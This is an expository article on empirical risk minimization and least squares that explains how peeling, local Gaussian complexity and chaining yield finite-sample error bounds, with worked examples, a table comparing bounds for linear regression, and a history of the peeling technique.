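# Peeling arguments and data-based error bounds for least squares and empirical risk minimization

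## What is being bounded, and why is an ordinary concentration inequality not enough?

Empirical risk minimization chooses, from a set of candidate functions, the one with the smallest average loss on a sample of data. Least-squares regression is the most familiar case, and picking the classifier with the fewest errors on a training set is another. The chosen function usually does worse on new data than on the sample, because the same data was used to choose and score it. Empirical process theory, the part of probability that studies the sample averages of many functions at once, gives upper bounds on how much worse it can do at a given sample size. Peeling sharpens these bounds by dividing the candidates into shells by their distance from the best one, bounding the random error on each shell, and adding up the probabilities that the shell bounds fail.

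### Risk, excess risk and design

The data are n independent observations Z_1, …, Z_n from an unknown distribution P. In regression, each Z_i is a pair (X_i, Y_i) of an input and a response. The candidate functions form a class F, such as all linear functions of p inputs. A loss ℓ_f(Z) measures the error of f on one observation, such as the squared loss (Y − f(X))². The risk R(f) is the expected loss on a new observation, and the empirical risk R_n(f) is the average loss over the sample. In common shorthand, Pg is the true mean of a function g and P_n g is its sample average, so R(f) = Pℓ_f and R_n(f) = P_nℓ_f.

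The empirical risk minimizer f̂ minimizes R_n over F, and f0 minimizes R over F. Most of the theory gives upper bounds on the excess risk of f̂, R(f̂) − R(f0). The excess risk compares f̂ with the best function in F, which may itself be poor. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, call the difference in risk between f0 and the best possible function the approximation error. The approximation error can vanish arbitrarily slowly unless one assumes something about the target, but bounds on the excess risk need no such assumption.

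For squared loss, the function with the lowest risk is the regression function f*, the mean of Y given X. Expanding the square gives R(f) = E Var(Y | X) + ‖f − f*‖², where ‖g‖, the population norm, is the root mean square of g over the input distribution. So if F contains f*, then f0 = f* and the excess risk of f̂ is exactly ‖f̂ − f0‖². *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) shows that if F does not contain f* but is convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its members, the excess risk is still at least ‖f̂ − f0‖². In both cases, an upper bound on the excess risk also bounds the squared distance from f̂ to f0.

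We also have to choose where to measure the error. Under fixed design, the inputs stay the same and only the responses are new, so distance means the empirical norm ‖g‖_n, the root mean square of g over the sample's inputs. Under random design, both inputs and responses are new. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) compare the two settings in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*. For linear least squares with p coefficients and noise variance σ², the squared error on new responses at the old inputs exceeds the training error by 2σ²p/n on average, whether or not the linear model is correct. The expected error at new inputs is at least as large as at the old ones for any input distribution and any f*, as long as the noise is independent of the inputs. This ordering can reverse in heavily regularized ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients toward zero, because the variance is lower at new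 inputs and the total error can be too.

### One function, chosen in advance

Take a single function g with values between a and b, and fix it before looking at the data. Then P_n g is an average of n independent terms with mean Pg, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large deviation:

Pr(|P_n g − Pg| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²).

*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives the standard proof. For any λ > 0, a centred sum S reaches t exactly when exp(λS) reaches exp(λt), so Markov's inequality bounds the probability that S reaches t by E exp(λS) divided by exp(λt). Because the summands are independent, E exp(λS) is a product of n expectations, one for each summand. The range of g bounds each of these expectations, and choosing λ to minimise the resulting bound gives the result.

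Only the range enters. Bernstein's inequality follows the same route but keeps the variance σ² of g when bounding each factor. If g never strays more than M from its mean,

Pr(|P_n g − Pg| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε² / (2σ² + 2Mε/3)).

Bernstein's inequality can give a much smaller bound than Hoeffding's. Bandeira and colleagues consider a variable that is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance. For the sum of 1,000 independent copies with p = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of reaching 20 in either direction by 1.6, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1. Bernstein's inequality bounds the same probability by about 0.00001.

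Setting Bernstein's right-hand side equal to a small number η and solving for ε yields the more useful form. With probability at least 1 − η,

|P_n g − Pg| ≤ σ√(2L/n) + 2ML/(3n), where L = log(2/η).

The standard deviation σ multiplies the term of order 1/√n, so when σ is tiny the bound is of order 1/n. Every rate faster than 1/√n in this subject relies on this separation of the two terms.

"With probability at least 1 − η" means that when a sample of size n is drawn from P, the inequality fails with probability at most η. Nobody can tell from the sample itself whether the inequality fails on it. The analyst chooses η, and because η enters through a logarithm, reducing it from 0.05 to 0.0005 only raises L from 3.7 to 8.3.

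An asymptotic rate is weaker than a finite-sample bound. Saying that the excess risk is O_p(1/n) means that for each η there are a constant C and a sample size N beyond which the excess risk stays below C/n with probability at least 1 − η. The notation leaves both C and N unspecified, and van der Laan points out that N may be arbitrarily large. If an analyst fits K models, and K grows with n, a rate for each model does not yield a rate that holds for all of them together. With finite-sample bounds, if each bound holds with probability at least 1 − η/K, then all K hold at once with probability at least 1 − η. This usually introduces an extra log K into the bound.

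### A thousand coin flips

Neither inequality applies to f̂. Their proofs use independence to factor the expectation of a product, and this step fails because every loss ℓ_f̂(Z_i) depends on f̂, which depends on the whole sample. Bousquet and colleagues explain that the small set of samples on which Hoeffding's bound fails differs from function to function. A given sample is therefore misleading for some functions in the class, and minimizing the training error tends to select one of them. If F contains every possible classifier, the inputs are continuous and the labels have no noise, then some function in F matches all the sample labels and is wrong everywhere else, so its training error is 0 and its true error is 1.

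Suppose 1,000 classifiers each guess the labels of 100 points by independent fair coin flips, so that each has true error 0.5. The binomial probability that a given classifier makes 34 errors or fewer is about 0.0009, so the expected number that do this well is 0.9, and the lowest training error is typically about 0.34. If someone applies the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality with η = 0.05 to the classifier with the lowest training error, as though they had chosen it before seeing the data, they would conclude that its true error is at most 0.34 + 0.12 = 0.46, when it is actually 0.5.

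The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For N functions with losses between 0 and 1, the chance that any of them has a true risk more than ε above its empirical risk is at most N exp(−2nε²). Hence, with probability at least 1 − η, every f in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √((log N + log(1/η)) / (2n)).

Because this bound holds for all of them simultaneously, it holds for whichever one the data select. In the example, the added term is 0.22, which raises the limit to 0.56, correctly above 0.5. The log N part alone is √(log 1000 / 200) = 0.19, close to the actual gap of 0.16. Most of the difference between the two comes from slack in Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a bound of 0.006 on a probability that is actually 0.0009. Bernstein's inequality gives 0.010, which is looser here because a fair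 coin already has the largest variance that a 0-or-1 loss can have.

The union bound adds the failure probabilities as if the functions never failed together, which is a better approximation for independent coin flips than for real models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues observed that many proposed models make similar predictions, and they proved that this similarity reduces overfitting to a reused test set. For an infinite class, such as all linear functions, log N is infinite even though most members are near copies of one another, so counting the functions is the wrong way to measure the class.

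### The basic inequality and the global bound

A bound on the excess risk can start from the one thing certain about f̂, namely that R_n(f̂) ≤ R_n(f0). Add and subtract the empirical risks:

R(f̂) − R(f0) = [R(f̂) − R_n(f̂)] + [R_n(f̂) − R_n(f0)] + [R_n(f0) − R(f0)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative. Dropping it and collecting the rest gives the basic inequality,

R(f̂) − R(f0) ≤ (P_n − P)(ℓ_f0 − ℓ_f̂).

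This inequality holds on every sample, with no probabilistic argument, for any loss and any class in which the two minimizers exist. We still have to control the right-hand side, which is random because both the average P_n and the function f̂ depend on the sample.

The blunt way to handle f̂ is to replace it by the worst function in F. Writing sup for the supremum, the largest value over the class,

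R(f̂) − R(f0) ≤ sup (P_n − P)(ℓ_f0 − ℓ_f) ≤ 2 sup |(P_n − P)ℓ_f|.

Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*, traces the bound by twice the supremum to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who developed the first general theory of empirical risk minimization in the late 1970s and early 1980s. This approach also works for infinite classes. For losses between 0 and 1, Bandeira and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − η every f satisfies R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + 2ℜ + √(log(1/η)/(2n)). Here ℜ is the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which is the expected value of the largest signed average loss over the class when each observation is given an independent random sign. It measures how well the class can fit pure noise, and it replaces log N. For linear functions with coefficient vectors of length at most B, on inputs of length at most r, the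 complexity is at most Br/√n, whatever the dimension of the inputs.

A sharper estimate of the supremum would still give a bound of order 1/√n. Let g be any function in F whose loss difference ℓ_f0 − ℓ_g has a standard deviation s above zero. By the central limit theorem, (P_n − P)(ℓ_f0 − ℓ_g) is approximately normal for large n, with mean zero and standard deviation s/√n. The supremum is at least as large as this variable, and it is never negative because f0 is in the class and contributes zero. Its expected value is therefore at least about 0.4 s/√n. A single function is enough to keep the bound at this order, even if it is far from f0 and has no prospect of being f̂. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) make the same criticism of global Rademacher averages in *Local Rademacher Complexities*. They argue that only a small part of the class matters, because the algorithm will probably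 pick a function with small error, but the average is taken over the whole class.

A very simple regression shows how much this can loosen the bound. Let Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let there be no inputs, and let F be the constants c between −1 and 1 under squared loss. The best constant is 0, the excess risk of c is c², and f̂ is the sample mean Ȳ. Since Y² − (Y − c)² = 2cY − c², the empirical process at c is 2cȲ. With n = 10,000, Ȳ is typically about 0.01 in size, so the true excess risk of f̂ is about 0.0001. The basic inequality, evaluated at c = Ȳ, gives a bound of 2Ȳ² = 0.0002. The supremum over F is reached at c = 1 or c = −1 and gives 2|Ȳ| = 0.02. The basic inequality therefore overstates the excess risk by a factor of 2, and taking the supremum increases the bound by another factor of 100.

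### From 1/√n to 1/n

In that example, the process 2cȲ is small when c is small. The variance of the loss difference is 4c², four times the excess risk, so this variance is small when the function is nearly optimal. The variance condition generalizes this property by requiring that Var(ℓ_f − ℓ_f0) ≤ B(R(f) − R(f0)) for some constant B. Many combinations of loss and class satisfy it, but some do not.

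Van der Laan uses a thought experiment to show what the condition buys. Pretend that a function f, fixed in advance, happens to satisfy the basic inequality, and write D for its excess risk. Bernstein's inequality bounds the right-hand side, and the variance condition replaces σ by √(BD):

D ≤ √(2BLD/n) + 2ML/(3n).

Now D stands on both sides. The square root is at most D/2 + BL/n, because the geometric mean of two numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. Moving D/2 to the left leaves

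D ≤ (2B + 4M/3) L/n.

If σ were held constant, the bound would be of order 1/√n instead of 1/n. For squared loss over a convex class, the corresponding bound on the distance ‖f − f0‖ would be of order n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). At n = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

The argument cannot treat f̂ as fixed in advance, because the basic inequality holds for f̂ as the minimizer of the empirical risk, and one generally cannot find a function that satisfies it before seeing the data. For a finite class, the union bound is enough to make the argument valid. Bousquet and colleagues combine it with Bernstein's inequality for classification and obtain an excess risk of order log(N/η)/n, provided the variance condition holds and the class contains the best possible classifier. For nonparametric classes, which are too rich to describe with a fixed number of parameters, van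 der Laan notes that a rate of 1/n is generally unattainable because controlling the fluctuations over so many functions at once adds a complexity term.

For an infinite class, we need a way to use the small variance near f0 before we have shown that f̂ is near f0. Koltchinskii sketches an iterative one. Let U(δ) be a high-probability upper bound on the difference |(P_n − P)(ℓ_f − ℓ_g)| over all pairs f and g whose excess risks are at most δ. Talagrand's inequality, which extends Bernstein's from a single function to a supremum, supplies such a bound. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the excess risk of f̂ is at most 1, so the basic inequality limits it to U(1). This places f̂ in the smaller set of functions with excess risk at most U(1), so the same inequality limits its excess risk to U(U(1)), and so on. In the favorable case U(δ) = √(δ/n) with n = 10,000, the successive limits are 0.01, 0.001,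 0.0003 and 0.0002, which approach the fixed point δ = U(δ), equal to 1/n. Each round adds a probability of failure, so the number of rounds has to stay small. Peeling reaches the same kind of fixed point by covering all the distances at once.

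## How does peeling produce an error bound for least squares?

Peeling is easiest to follow in regression with fixed inputs and Gaussian noise. The inputs x_1, …, x_n are constants, and the responses are Y_i = f*(x_i) + σw_i, where w_1, …, w_n are independent standard normal variables and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The class F contains f* and is star-shaped around it, meaning that for every f in F, the segment from f* to f lies in F. Any convex class that contains f* has this property, and the linear functions and the nondecreasing functions both form convex classes.

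The proof below shows that, for any η between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − η,

‖f̂ − f*‖_n² ≤ max(δ_n², 128σ² log(2/η)/n).

The critical radius δ_n depends on how well the functions near f* can fit pure noise. The other term in the bound is of order 1/n for every class, so δ_n² determines the rate for rich classes.

### The error appears on both sides

Because f* is in F, the least-squares estimator f̂ fits the responses at least as well as f* does. Substitute Y_i = f*(x_i) + σw_i into the two sums of squares and expand them. The terms σ²w_i² cancel, which leaves the fixed-design form of the basic inequality:

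½‖f̂ − f*‖_n² ≤ (σ/n) Σ w_i (f̂(x_i) − f*(x_i)).

The right-hand side is the average product of the noise and the estimation error f̂ − f*, so f̂ can be far from f* only if this error is strongly correlated with the noise.

If f̂ − f* were a fixed function, the right-hand side would be normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖f̂ − f*‖_n/√n. Dividing both sides by ‖f̂ − f*‖_n would then give a squared error of order 1/n, as in the previous section's thought experiment.

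But f̂ depends on the noise, so we replace it by the worst function at the same distance or nearer. Let Z(r) be the supremum of (1/n) Σ w_i (f(x_i) − f*(x_i)) over all f in F with ‖f − f*‖_n ≤ r. The basic inequality then gives

½‖f̂ − f*‖_n² ≤ σZ(‖f̂ − f*‖_n).

Probability theory gives good bounds on Z(r) when r is a constant, but here the radius r is random and depends on the same noise as Z. So far, f̂ could still land at a distance where Z is unusually large. Setting r to the largest distance possible in F avoids this problem, but it loses the benefit of a small radius and leads back to the global bound.

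### Local complexity and the critical radius

The expected value of Z(r) is the Gaussian local complexity of F around f*:

G_n(r) = E sup { (1/n) Σ w_i (f(x_i) − f*(x_i)) : f in F, ‖f − f*‖_n ≤ r }.

By the basic inequality, a function at distance exactly r can be the least-squares estimator only if its noise term is at least r²/2. If σG_n(r) is well below r²/2, this should rarely happen. The proof uses the condition

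σG_n(δ) ≤ δ²/8,

and δ_n is the smallest positive radius that satisfies it. The constant is 8 instead of 2 to leave room for the width of the shells and for Z to exceed its mean.

Star-shapedness extends this condition at one radius to all larger ones. Take r > δ and any f in F within distance r of f*. Move f toward f* until its distance has shrunk by the factor δ/r. The resulting function is still in F and lies within δ of f*, and its noise term is δ/r times that of f. Hence

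Z(r) ≤ (r/δ) Z(δ)

for every noise vector, and taking expectations gives G_n(r) ≤ (r/δ) G_n(δ). Combined with the condition at δ, this yields σG_n(r) ≤ rδ/8 for every r ≥ δ. So as the distance grows, the typical noise term grows at most linearly, while the r²/2 that it has to reach grows quadratically. Distant functions are therefore much less likely to be chosen than functions just outside δ.

### How far the supremum strays from its mean

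We also need to know how much Z(r) can exceed G_n(r). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the noise vector from w to w′ changes each function's noise term by at most (r/√n)‖w − w′‖₂. The supremum of these terms changes by at most the same amount, so Z(r) is Lipschitz in w with constant r/√n.

Gaussian Lipschitz concentration applies to any such function. If h has Lipschitz constant L and w is a vector of independent standard normal variables, then

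Pr(h(w) ≥ E h(w) + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)).

The bound does not involve the number of observations except through L, and it does not involve the number of functions in the class at all. For the supremum it gives

Pr(σZ(r) ≥ σG_n(r) + t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(2σ²r²)).

The richness of F therefore affects the bound only through the mean. A union bound would have added a separate failure probability for each function in F.

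*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this inequality in Lean 4, as part of about 30,000 lines of formal proofs that also cover a localized analysis of least squares. The researchers planned the proofs, and an AI coding agent wrote the formal steps. The proof of the inequality relies mainly on the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality, Ent(g²) ≤ 2E‖∇g‖², where Ent(u) = E[u log u] − (E u) log(E u).

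To get from there to concentration, suppose that h is differentiable with a gradient of length at most L, and set g² = exp(λh) for some λ > 0. The gradient of g is (λ/2)g∇h, so

Ent(exp(λh)) ≤ (λ²L²/2) E exp(λh).

Divide both sides by λ² E exp(λh). The left-hand side becomes the derivative, with respect to λ, of (1/λ) log E exp(λh), so this derivative is at most L²/2. As λ approaches zero, (1/λ) log E exp(λh) approaches E h. Integrating therefore gives

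E exp(λ(h − E h)) ≤ exp(λ²L²/2),

and Markov's inequality with λ = t/L² finishes the proof, just as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality.

One gap remains, because a supremum such as Z(r) can have kinks where it is not differentiable. Averaging h over a small enough neighbourhood of each point smooths the kinks and changes h as little as we like, without raising the Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues remark that textbooks often skip such approximation arguments, which a formal proof has to spell out.

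### Cutting the class into shells

Now fix any δ ≥ δ_n. For m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let shell m consist of the functions f in F with

2^(m−1)δ < ‖f − f*‖_n ≤ 2^m δ.

If f̂ is farther than δ from f*, it lies in exactly one shell. Suppose that this is shell m, and write r = 2^m δ for its outer radius. The distance from f̂ to f* is more than r/2, so the left-hand side of the basic inequality is more than r²/8. The right-hand side is at most σZ(r). Therefore f̂ can lie in shell m only if

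σZ(r) > r²/8.

The radius r in this event is a constant, so the concentration inequality applies. The mean of σZ(r) is at most rδ/8, and since δ is at most r/2, this is at most r²/16. For the event to happen, σZ(r) must exceed its mean by at least r²/16. Putting t = r²/16 into the concentration inequality bounds the probability by exp(−nr²/(512σ²)), which in terms of δ is

Pr(f̂ is in shell m) ≤ exp(−n 2^(2m−9) δ²/σ²).

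It remains to add these up. Let q = exp(−nδ²/(128σ²)), which is the bound for the first shell. The bound for shell m is q raised to the power 4^(m−1), and this is at most q^m. The sum over all shells is then at most q/(1 − q), which is no more than 2q if q is at most one half. If q is larger than that, 2q is above 1 and is trivially a bound on the probability. In every case,

Pr(‖f̂ − f*‖_n > δ) ≤ 2 exp(−nδ²/(128σ²)) for every δ ≥ δ_n.

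Setting the right-hand side equal to η and solving for δ² gives the bound at the start of the section. Summing over the infinitely many shells contributes at most a factor of 2, because each shell's failure probability is at most the fourth power of the previous shell's.

Doubling the radius is convenient but not necessary. Gaïffas and Guilloux (2009), in *Learning and adaptive estimation for marker-dependent counting processes*, divide their class by excess risk instead of distance and let the levels grow by any fixed factor above 1.

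The constants depend much more on how one controls the noise inside each shell. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, use doubling shells in a problem with bounded noise. They estimate the VC dimension of a set of classifiers, a measure of the set's richness, by using least squares to fit a one-parameter curve to simulated errors, averaged over m runs at each of k settings. They bound the supremum by chaining, which approximates the functions in a shell by finer and finer finite sets, rather than splitting it into a mean and a deviation. Their final failure probability is 13 exp(−mkδ²/36,864). If σ² is their variance bound for the averaged noise, 1/(4m), the exponent becomes −kδ²/(147,456σ²). The Gaussian proof has 128 in place of 147,456.

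### A lemma for any random radius

The proof above uses the fact that f̂ minimizes the sum of squares. Xia and Wainwright (2024), in *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training*, prove a peeling lemma that does not need this. They study prediction when most of the responses are missing and use the lemma for several error terms.

Let Z(r) now be the supremum of any empirical process over the functions of norm at most r. Suppose that for each fixed r ≥ s, the probability that Z(r) ≥ Q(r, t) is at most e^(−t), where Q increases with r and at most doubles when r doubles. Let U be a random radius that always lies between s and b. It may depend on the data in any way. Then

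Pr(Z(U) ≥ 2Q(U, t)) ≤ ⌈log₂(2b/s)⌉ e^(−t),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

The proof divides the range of U, rather than the class, into intervals whose endpoints double. If U lies between 2^(m−1)s and 2^m s, then Z(U) is at most Z(2^m s), while 2Q(U, t) is at least 2Q(2^(m−1)s, t), which is at least Q(2^m s, t). So if Z(U) exceeds 2Q(U, t), then Z(2^m s) exceeds Q(2^m s, t), which happens with probability at most e^(−t) because the radius 2^m s is fixed. Adding these probabilities over all the intervals gives the factor in front of e^(−t), which is the number of intervals.

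For least squares, we can take Q(r, t) = rδ_n/8 + σr√(2t/n), which bounds σZ(r) for every r ≥ δ_n. The basic inequality and the lemma together then give

‖f̂ − f*‖_n ≤ max(δ_n, δ_n/2 + 4σ√(2t/n))

outside an event of probability ⌈log₂(2b/δ_n)⌉ e^(−t), where b is the largest possible distance. With b = 2 and δ_n = 0.08 there are six ranges. To keep the total failure probability at 0.05, t has to be log(6/0.05) = 4.8 instead of log(1/0.05) = 3.0. If δ_n shrinks like a power of n, the number of ranges grows like log n, and the addition to t grows only like log log n.

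The direct proof avoids even this drawback. It allows a deviation of r²/16, which grows faster than the typical fluctuation of Z(r), so the failure probability falls as the shells get larger. In the lemma, Q grows only in proportion to r, and every range has the same failure probability. But the lemma bounds the process at any random radius, whether or not a minimizer produced it. Xia and Wainwright also use it to compare the empirical norm of f̂ − f* with its population norm.

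### A shortcut for star-shaped classes

Under the assumptions of this section, shells are not actually necessary. The inequality Z(r) ≤ (r/δ)Z(δ) holds for every noise vector and every r ≥ δ, so it also holds when r is random. Suppose that ‖f̂ − f*‖_n > δ and put r = ‖f̂ − f*‖_n. The basic inequality becomes

½r² ≤ σZ(r) ≤ (r/δ) σZ(δ),

and hence σZ(δ) ≥ rδ/2 > δ²/2. In geometric terms, this moves f̂ along the segment toward f* until it reaches distance δ, and the noise term there is still too large. Only one supremum at one fixed radius needs controlling.

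The condition on δ can be weaker too. If σG_n(δ) ≤ δ²/4, then σZ(δ) must exceed its mean by at least δ²/4, so

Pr(‖f̂ − f*‖_n > δ) ≤ exp(−nδ²/(32σ²)).

This has a smaller constant than the peeled bound and a shorter proof. In *Generic chaining and the l1-penalty*, van de Geer (2012) studies penalized estimators, whose fitting criterion includes a term that grows with the size of the coefficients. When the loss is convex in the parameters, her proof places the estimator in a suitable neighbourhood from the start and can also avoid peeling. For mixture models, where the loss is not convex, she refers to analyses that use peeling.

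Peeling is therefore most useful when we cannot scale a distant function down to a chosen radius without leaving the class. The shell proof used star-shapedness only to bound the mean on the larger shells. If we already know that σG_n(r) ≤ r²/16 at each of the radii r = 2δ, 4δ, 8δ and so on, the rest of the proof holds unchanged for a class of any shape.

In regression with a breakpoint, each function follows one straight line up to an unknown point and another line after it. If f* jumps at zero, its average with a function that jumps elsewhere has two jumps and falls outside the class, so the class is not star-shaped around f*. Van de Geer's *A Note on Rates of Convergence in Least Squares Estimation* (August 1986) analyzes this class shell by shell, for evenly spaced inputs and noise with enough finite moments. Instead of star-shapedness, she assumed a limit on the number of small balls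 needed to cover each shell. When f* jumps, ‖f̂ − f*‖_n is of order 1/√n, and the error in the estimated breakpoint is of order 1/n.

The same report gives an example of a star-shaped class with two parameters for which van de Geer finds a squared error of order (log log n)/n instead of 1/n. The true function is zero, and each function in the class equals a constant a up to a breakpoint and zero after it. The class is star-shaped because shrinking a keeps a function in the class. The estimator can place the breakpoint after any of the n inputs, so it picks the initial stretch of data whose noise has the most extreme standardized average. G_n takes the supremum over all breakpoints before it takes the expectation, so it includes this freedom, which a parameter count would miss.

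### Ten coefficients

For linear regression, we can compare the bounds with the exact expected error. Let F be the linear functions of d inputs, and suppose that a function's values at the n sample inputs determine its d coefficients. The vectors of values of functions in F at these inputs form a d-dimensional subspace, and f̂ − f* at these inputs is σ times the projection of the noise vector onto it. The squared length of this projection has mean d, so E‖f̂ − f*‖_n² = σ²d/n.

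For the peeled bound we need G_n. Among the functions within distance r of f*, the one that correlates best with the noise points in the direction of the projection. So Z(r) is r/√n times the length of the projection, and that length has mean at most √d. This gives G_n(r) ≤ r√(d/n). The condition σG_n(δ) ≤ δ²/8 then holds at δ = 8σ√(d/n), and the peeled bound is

δ² = 64σ²d/n.

The shortcut's condition, σG_n(δ) ≤ δ²/4, gives 16σ²d/n.

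To get a global bound, suppose we know that ‖f̂ − f*‖_n is at most 2, for example because we keep only the linear functions with values between −1 and 1 at the sample inputs. (This restriction can only lower the exact error.) Then ‖f̂ − f*‖_n² ≤ 2σZ(2), and the right-hand side has expected value at most 4σ√(d/n). The results for d = 10 and σ = 1 are as follows.

| | Formula | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
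|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expected error | σ²d/n | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Shortcut | 16σ²d/n | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| Peeled bound | 64σ²d/n | 0.64 | 0.0064 |
| Global bound | 4σ√(d/n) | 0.40 | 0.04 |

At n = 1,000 the global bound is smaller than the peeled one, despite its slower rate. The two are equal at n = 256σ²d, which is 2,560 here, and at n = 100,000 the peeled bound is about a sixth of the global one. Until n reaches the thousands, the constant 64 matters as much as the exponent of n.

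The table compares bounds on the expected error, although the peeled bound and the shortcut are high-probability bounds. Converting them to bounds on the expectation adds less than 0.002 at n = 1,000. The global bound must be larger to hold with a stated probability. At 95 percent it becomes 0.71 at n = 1,000, because the concentration inequality adds 0.31 for the deviation of Z(2) from its mean. The peeled bound stays at 0.64, since its failure probability is already below 0.01. When both bounds must hold with 95 percent probability, the peeled bound is smaller from about n = 800 onward. The actual error of f̂ stays below 0.018 with 95 percent probability.

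The excess factor of 64 has three sources, each contributing a factor of 4. The first is the basic inequality, which uses the fact that f̂ fits better than f* but ignores that f̂ is a projection. Even with exact knowledge of the noise, this inequality gives an expected error bound of 4σ²d/n. The second is the width of the shells, because the proof compares the noise term at a shell's outer edge with the squared distance at its inner edge, which is half as far out. The third is the room left for random deviations, since the mean can be at most half of the threshold. The shortcut avoids the second source because it has no shells.

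The three sources do not depend on n, so the peeled bound is 64 times the exact expected error at every sample size. The global bound is 40 times the exact error at n = 1,000 and 400 times at n = 100,000. The bounds on the probability that f̂ lies in the first, second and third shells are 0.007, 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻³⁵, so nearly all of the bound on the failure probability comes from functions between δ and 2δ away.

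### Where peeling came from

Van de Geer developed the least-squares argument in a series of works at the Centre for Mathematics and Computer Science in Amsterdam. In *A New Approach to Least Squares Estimation, with Applications* (March 1986), she proved that the estimator converges to the true function under a condition on the richness of the class, but gave no rate. She handled functions of unbounded size by dividing each function g by 1 + ‖g‖ and did not use shells.

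The report of August 1986 starts from the basic inequality, splits the functions far from the truth into shells at doubling distances, and sums the failure probabilities over the shells. For classes with a finite dimension r, it assumes that the noise has a finite moment of order 2p, with p greater than r. The chance that the error exceeds L/√n is then at most a constant times L^(−(2p−r)). Under this assumption, the failure probabilities fall as a power of the distance instead of exponentially, but still fast enough for the sum to converge.

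Her doctoral thesis, *Regression Analysis and Empirical Processes* (van de Geer, 1987), followed in September. In it she writes out shells from 2^j δ_n to 2^(j+1) δ_n and, for noise with light tails, obtains a failure probability of the form exp(−M′L²nδ_n²) at distance Lδ_n. This has the same form as the Gaussian bound above, but with an unspecified constant M′. She credits work by Lucien Le Cam (1973) and Lucien Birgé (1983) with inspiring the chapter. Both had related the speed of estimation to the number of small balls needed to cover a set of distributions.

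In the 2012 paper, van de Geer traces the peeling device to Kenneth Alexander's 1985 paper *Rates of growth for weighted empirical processes*, and the name to her own book of 2000. A weighted empirical process divides each function's fluctuation by a measure of the function's size. Dividing the basic inequality for least squares by the error ‖f̂ − f*‖_n produces a ratio of this kind. Half the error is at most the noise term divided by the error, so a bound on the largest such ratio gives a bound on the error. Peeling controls the ratio by cutting the class into shells on which the denominator is nearly constant. Alexander continued this work in *Rates of growth and sample moduli for weighted empirical processes* (1987). Giné and Koltchinskii cite both papers in *Concentration inequalities and asymptotic results for ratio type empirical processes* (2006).

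Chambaz (2006), in *Testing the order of a model*, instead credits the original idea to the statistician Peter Huber and describes peeling as a way to find convergence rates for estimators in nonstandard settings.

The dates are consistent with van de Geer's attribution to Alexander, whose paper appeared the year before her report. But her report, dated August 1986, does not list Alexander among its references, so she may well have arrived at the shells independently of Alexander, through Birgé's work. If we leave Huber's claim open, Alexander was probably the first to slice weighted processes, and van de Geer's report was probably the first to use the idea to derive an error bound for least squares.

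## How fast does the bound shrink for common function classes?

For linear functions, we could bound the local complexity G_n directly. For most other classes, the usual method is to count how many functions it takes to approximate every member of the class to within a given error. These counts are known for many classes, and a general argument converts them into bounds on G_n and therefore on the critical radius δ_n. We still consider least squares with fixed inputs, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and f* in F.

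### Covering numbers

The covering number N(ε) of a set of functions is the smallest number of balls of radius ε, in the empirical norm, that together contain the set. Its logarithm, log N(ε), is the metric entropy. Dividing the metric entropy by log 2 gives the number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify a member of the set to within ε.

A ball of radius R in d dimensions has N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2R/ε)^d. Halving ε therefore adds at most d log 2 to the resulting bound on the entropy log N(ε).

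A nondecreasing function with values between 0 and 1 can be approximated by rounding it up to the nearest multiple of ε. The rounded function has about 1/ε levels and can reach each level at any of the n inputs, so there are roughly n^(1/ε) rounded functions and the entropy is at most about (1/ε) log n. Van de Geer's report of August 1986 gives a bound of order 1/ε, without the factor log n, so halving ε doubles the bound.

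### Approximation at finer and finer scales

Let F(δ) be the set of functions in F within distance δ of f*. The largest of N normal variables, each with mean zero and standard deviation at most s, has expected value at most s√(2 log N), whether or not the variables are independent. The noise term of a function in F(δ) has standard deviation at most δ/√n, so if F(δ) contained only N functions, G_n(δ) would be at most δ√(2 log N/n).

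For an infinite class, we can bound G_n(δ) by covering F(δ) with balls of radius ε and replacing each function by the nearest centre, but this bound is too crude for rich classes. The replacement changes the expected supremum by at most ε, so G_n(δ) is at most about ε + δ√(2 log N(ε)/n). The condition σG_n(δ) ≤ δ²/8 then requires ε to be at most a multiple of δ². If the entropy log N(ε) is 1/ε, the second term and δ_n² are both of order 1/√n, which is no better than the global bound. The bound is loose because it counts a separate fluctuation of size δ/√n for every centre, although neighbouring centres have almost the same noise term.

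Chaining uses covers at many scales instead. Set ε_k = 2^(−k)δ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and take a smallest cover of F(δ) at each scale. For a function f in F(δ), let f_k be the nearest centre in the cover at scale ε_k, and let f_0 = f*. Then

f − f* = (f_1 − f_0) + (f_2 − f_1) + (f_3 − f_2) + …

Each link f_k − f_(k−1) has norm at most ε_k + ε_(k−1) = 3ε_k, and there are at most N(ε_k)N(ε_(k−1)) ≤ N(ε_k)² links at this scale. By the fact about normal variables, the largest noise term among them has expected value at most 6ε_k√(log N(ε_k)/n), where N(ε_k) grows and ε_k shrinks as the scale gets finer.

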